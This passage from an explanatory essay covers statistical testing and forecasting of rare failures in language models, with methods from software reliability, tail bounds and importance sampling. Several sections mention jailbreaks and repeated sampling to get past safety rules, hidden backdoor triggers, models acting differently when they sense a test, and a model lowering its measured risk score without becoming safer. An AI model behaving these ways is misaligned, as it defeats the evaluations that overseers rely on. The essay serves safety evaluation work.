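The developer needs slightly more than the three billion clean cases in the fourth row to expect fewer than one failure in a billion outputs. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in that many outputs is still 63%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer needs the 58 billion clean cases in the last row.

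Typical tests are far smaller. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They point out that a test can miss failures for this reason alone, even if its queries are perfectly representative. If p₁, …, p_N are the chances that each of N queries produces a failure, the chance of at least one failure is

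1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

If each of ten million queries fails one time in a million, running them all once will almost certainly produce at least one failure, but a developer who tested any one of them 1,000 times would probably see none.

### The same problem in software reliability

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

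Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long a test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one fails would take 114 years. That single failure would still be too little data for a precise estimate.

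One exception is a system that rarely receives an input but processes it quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard takes only about 16 days. Language models partly fit this description, since a developer can run many copies in parallel. A company whose model already answers billions of queries a day could probably generate three billion test outputs.

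Checking the outputs is harder, and Butler and Finelli warn that determining whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per output, people would need about 25,000 working years to check three billion outputs. An automatic checker is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, finding none in three billion outputs only supports a limit of two failures in a billion. The developer also has to estimate what share the checker misses, which requires examples of the kind of failure that the test has not found.

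Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required standard for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to reveal first the faults that cause frequent failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean results don't fully carry over to the repaired version. The same applies to a language model that a developer retrains after a failed test.

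Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit without a confidence level. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. Similarly, after n clean outputs, the chance that the next N are all clean is about n/(n + N). For a billion future outputs, this chance is 0.1% after a million clean test outputs and 75% after three billion. A more confident conclusion has to come from evidence the observer had before the test. In their example, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that figure from the start.

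According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### When deployment differs from the test

CVaR offers some protection if deployment doesn't match the test. By the dual representation, a CVaR of at most c limits the mean loss to c under any shift that makes no case more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.01 that factor is 100, so if 1% of test queries are medical, the same limit holds for a service that receives only medical queries, provided their mix is the same as in the test.

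The guarantee after such a shift is weaker because it bounds the mean loss instead of the CVaR. By Markov's inequality, the limit on the probability of a loss of t or more rises from αc/t to c/t. With α = 0.01, c = 0.1 and t = 1, it rises from one output in 1,000 to one in ten. To keep a CVaR guarantee at tail fraction α after a shift by a factor of up to k, the developer must certify CVaR at α/k before the shift, which takes about k times as many cases to keep the same number in the tail.

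No choice of α covers cases that had no chance of appearing in the test, such as queries about a product that didn't exist yet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should assume such cases will arise, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Its example is a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the safety estimate from those miles may no longer hold.

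Users who look for failures can change the distribution much more than ordinary drift does. Suppose the prompts that cause a model to fail make up one test case in a billion. At α = 0.01, a permitted shift can raise their share to at most one in 10 million. But an attacker who discovers such a prompt can send only that prompt. If it spreads online and appears in one request in 10,000, a billion requests will produce 100,000 failures instead of one.

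According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, although testers took longer to find one in newer models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

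Attackers can also repeat a prompt that usually fails. Jones and colleagues find that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) that seem ineffective sometimes work if a user samples enough responses. If a jailbreak has a one in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer can draw the test cases from attacks instead of ordinary traffic. The certificate then holds for attackers who behave like the ones in the test, but not for a more skilful attacker or one who learns from each refusal, because their attacks follow a different distribution.

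The model's own behaviour can also differ between test and deployment. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the most advanced models have become more aware of when they are being tested, and a model that acts on this awareness may give unrepresentative results even on representative prompts. Backdoors cause a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. If the trigger never appears in the test distribution, its probability there is zero, and reweighting by any finite factor 1/α leaves it at zero.

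### Harm that the loss doesn't record

A certificate limits the loss the developer measured. A scorer for toxic language may give a low score to polite instructions for making a poison, in which case the certificate doesn't cover them. Adding test cases doesn't help, because the same scorer rates them.

Writing a loss that captures all serious harm is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world as well as the words in the response. Developers therefore use proxies that are easier to measure. A proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimizes it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Harm can also result from a series of outputs that each look harmless.

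If losses run from 0 to 1, an abusive insult and instructions for a weapon may both score 1, and the certificate then limits only their combined frequency. Giving the instructions a loss of 1,000 separates them, but it also raises the largest possible loss, so the certified CVaR is 1,000 times as large even if the test contains no harmful outputs. Dividing by the new loss gives the same limit as before, about 3/n, on how often the model could produce such instructions.

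### Failures that come together

The bounds assume independent test cases, which large automated tests may not provide. Suppose an evaluator writes 3,000 attack templates and generates 1,000 variants of each. If all variants of a template succeed or fail together, three million clean outputs provide no more evidence than 3,000 independent ones. They support a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

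Failures in deployment can also share a cause. All copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so a newly published attack can affect them all on the same day. A certificate for individual outputs counts a million failures in one day the same as a million over ten years, even if the first would do far more damage. To show with 95% confidence that mass failures happen on fewer than one day in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent days without one, or more than eight years.

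Correlated failures also limit how much a backup can help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining several models to detect malicious inputs. If two components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². The combined rate could then be too small to test, even though a developer can test each component's rate.

Engineers hoped to achieve the same thing by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only three inputs in a trillion. If they always fail on the same inputs, voting makes no difference and the rate remains one in a million. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence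 would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even when the teams never communicate, some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Language models trained on similar data could plausibly share difficult inputs as well.

Testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at three failures in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

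### Can anything guarantee safety at this scale?

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that developers of dangerous systems need quantitative guarantees that don't rest on testing alone. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the collapse rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check. Ad hoc testing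 is level 1, and a sound upper limit on the failure probability is level 9. A CVaR certificate also gives an upper limit, but that limit can be wrong with probability δ and applies to the test distribution.

Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The more fundamental problem is that a proof concerns a formal description of a system and its environment, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems.

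A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how close this match must be. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model also meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this bound to be 95% over a billion steps, ε can be at most about 5 in 100 billion. That is the failure rate in the last row of the table, and establishing it by sampling alone would take the same 58 billion clean cases.

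They have several answers to doubts about world models. The model can include its own uncertainty. Where people are too complex to predict, it can include a range of possible behaviours, and the system must be safe for all of them. This avoids estimating a small probability for each behaviour, which is an advantage over sampling, but the range may be so wide that it rules out many useful actions or so narrow that it omits what people actually do. They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That argument is weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect of the system's actions.

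The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens and computers that provably block logins without the right credentials. Specifying "never give harmful advice" for a general chatbot is much harder.

Butler and Finelli see only two options for those who rely on experiments, and dislike both. They can accept a less demanding reliability requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be ultra-reliable. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000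 independent, failure-free cases, which is feasible for many AI systems. The overall risk still depends on whether the other safeguards fail at the same time.

Tail bounds are most useful for harms that are frequent enough to appear in a test and vary in severity, such as rude replies, wrong labels or mildly misleading advice. With 10,000 test cases and α = 0.05, the tail sample size is 500. If the certified CVaR is 0.2, at most 2% of outputs have a loss of 0.5 or more, and every group that makes up at least 5% of cases has a mean loss of at most 0.2. Snell and colleagues suggest that developers could use their bounds to answer questions from regulators and make risk more equal across groups.

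## Can failures too rare to appear in a test be forecast?

After n test cases with no failures, a certificate can't bound the failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Going beyond this limit requires an assumption. Forecasts assume that the tail has a regular shape, so that the moderately bad cases in a test predict how bad the rarest ones will be. They therefore lose the main strength of a certificate, which is that it holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The main study of such forecasts for language models covered deployments 10 to 900 times larger than the test. Most forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but some missed by far more.

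### Extending the tail beyond the data

When α is below 1/n, empirical CVaR is just the largest loss in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in random data, offers a way past this point. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) relies on its main result about tails, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Take only the losses above a high threshold u, and measure how far each exceeds it. For most standard continuous distributions, these excesses come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

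P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The number σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly large losses become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

The peaks-over-threshold method fits ξ and σ to the observed excesses and treats the fitted curve as the true tail. Let s be the share of cases above u. The closed formulas in *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk* (2023) then give, for any α below s,

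VaR = u + (σ/ξ) ( (s/α)^ξ − 1 ),

CVaR = u + (σ/ξ) ( (s/α)^ξ / (1 − ξ) − 1 ).

CVaR exists only if ξ is below 1, because otherwise the mean excess is infinite. (*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), which uses the method to train cautious policies, allows ξ = 1, but the mean is already infinite there.)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test losses exceed u = 1, and σ = 0.5. The table shows extrapolations to α = 0.00001, a tail from which the test would probably contain no losses.

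| ξ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 63 |

The data can't easily distinguish these shapes. If the true ξ is 0.25, the maximum-likelihood estimate from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.125, so a 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.5. Over that interval, CVaR could be anywhere from about 6 to 50, even if σ is refitted for each ξ. A lower threshold would supply more excesses, but the generalized Pareto curve may not describe the tail there, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes.

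### Forecasting from near misses

A yes-or-no failure has no moderate values to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues get round this by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. The elicitation probability of a query, p, is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for one half. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and fit a straight line,

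log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The score that one query in n should exceed is then −(log n + b)/a. (The paper has the wrong sign on b.) Using this formula amounts to assuming ξ = 0 for the scores.

On this scale, a straight line means that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁵ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Then −log p has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. The line predicts that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−1.8), or 1.6%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^(−1.08), or 8.3%.

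The straight-line assumption comes from an analogy with training. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training, and picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so −log p might follow a similar law. Extreme value theory makes the assumption plausible for many distributions but doesn't establish it for this one.

For the main experiments, an automated red-teaming model wrote 100,000 queries seeking dangerous information on each of 19 topics. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log p log-normal.

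| Forecast | Measure | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest elicitation probability | Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set probability | Average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | Average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

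The straight-line forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least roughly 2,500.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. This probability is a proxy for the chance that the model reveals the same information in any wording. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but its queries had much higher elicitation probabilities.

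Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, small enough to be used as test sets. A billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000. They also point out that ten scores depend heavily on which queries are in the evaluation set, that this set may not reach the part of the tail where the line holds, and that the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates. They didn't study what happens when the kind of query changes, including when attackers adapt.

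### When the line is wrong

The forecast did worse in a later test on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of 2,050 others, although that set was only about eight times as large.

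Errors in these forecasts can come from chance, from the curvature of the tail, and from kinds of input missing from the evaluation set. Chance alone tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten scores, which may be why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. A tail heavier than exponential tends to make the forecast too low.

Curvature can show up as highest scores that bend away from the line, or as a forecast that changes when the developer fits it to more scores. The developer can also forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 and then check the result. But ten points reveal only strong curvature. Even if the true ξ is 0, its estimate from ten excesses has a standard error of about 0.3, so the developer can't rule out a much heavier tail.

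Evaluation scores don't reflect types of input missing from the evaluation set. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a type that makes the model fail half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, but a million deployment queries would include about ten, causing about five failures. Fitting a better curve to those 1,000 scores can't solve this, because the scores are the same as if the type didn't exist. A certificate based on 1,000 failure-free responses does allow for the hidden type, because it only bounds the failure rate below 3 in 1,000.

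Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the line fits, instead of changing the forecaster. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The method needs deployment-sized sets of prompts for training, and a model could learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer. They checked for this in the password game by sampling longer replies and found no leaks.

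### Making rare outputs appear more often

Importance sampling oversamples likely failures and corrects for this by multiplying each failure found by p/q, where p is the true distribution of cases and q is the one the developer draws from. Suppose failing inputs have a total probability of one in a million, and the developer finds a q that raises the total to 1% by scaling each failing input's probability equally. Each failure then counts as 1/10,000. Ten thousand draws produce about 100 failures and an estimate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million draws for the same precision. But if q misses the failing inputs, the estimate is zero.

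In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared this approach with one that does not search for failures. They used language models with one, two and four layers and inputs made of independently drawn tokens (short pieces of text). Each method had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top-ranked output. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using about 4.3 billion random inputs, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

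One importance-sampling method raised the probability of tokens that pushed the model towards the target, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that had this effect together. Other methods modelled the activations, the internal numbers from which the network computes its output. The better version split the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It treated these parts as independent, so it could pair any first part with any second part and turn 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

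Both importance-sampling methods beat the activation methods. The one that uses a random walk did better on larger models, and the one that treats positions separately did better on smaller ones. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation methods because searching for failures can be hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

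The ranking depended on how they scored the methods. They had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have, partly to deal with estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation method tended to overestimate. The paper also tested a splitting method, which breaks a rare event into stages, such as six stages of probability one in ten for an event of one in a million. Splitting did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the activation method did best because its errors tended to be overestimates.

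*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk for complete responses rather than single tokens. The method samples from a copy of the model pushed towards unsafe answers, then reweights the results. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The paper also reports that harmless-looking rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the elicitation probability of one phrasing is a poor guide to others. The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on an automatic judge of harm.

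*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a splitting method that needs only the models' responses. It estimates, from as few as 200 evaluations, how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but aren't deployment rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a learned sampling distribution and reports relative standard errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million cases for that precision.

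Modelling activations has advanced mainly in theory. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a simple network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method's advantage over sampling grows as events become rarer. But the networks have random weights, and nobody has shown that the method works for trained language models.

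### A forecast checked against deployment

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted and 35.2 observed, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the production environment closely enough.

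Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't cover the rarest failures, because it counts failures and doesn't extrapolate a tail. Their results also suggest that tail forecasts would be limited by the same mismatch between simulation and deployment, even if the tail's assumed shape were exactly right.

### Forecasts as evidence

Importance sampling can give a lower confidence bound on the failure rate. Its estimate is never negative and, if the sampling distribution q is fixed in advance, equals the true rate on average. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate with probability at most 5%, so the true rate is at least one twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence.

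An upper limit on the failure rate is harder to obtain. Suppose a developer draws n test inputs from a distribution q instead of the deployment distribution p, and none causes a failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate under p is then at most about 3W/n, where W is the largest value of p/q on any input that could cause a failure. Sampling from p would give a limit of about 3/n, so sampling from q improves on it only if W is below 1. Since p/q averages 1 over draws from q, W can be below 1 only if some inputs can't cause failures, and the developer has to know from another source which inputs those are.

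Tail forecasts have no such limit in either direction, but a high one is still useful because it gives the developer a reason to search for failing queries. Finding one confirms that the model can fail, whatever the shape of the tail. Forecasts can also guide the search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap red-teaming model and a more expensive one under a fixed budget. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked the better one 79% of the time.

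A low forecast is weaker evidence than a high one, because the forecast would also be low if the evaluation had left out the kind of query that causes failures. It can support releasing a model only alongside a separate argument that the evaluation included every kind of query that matters.
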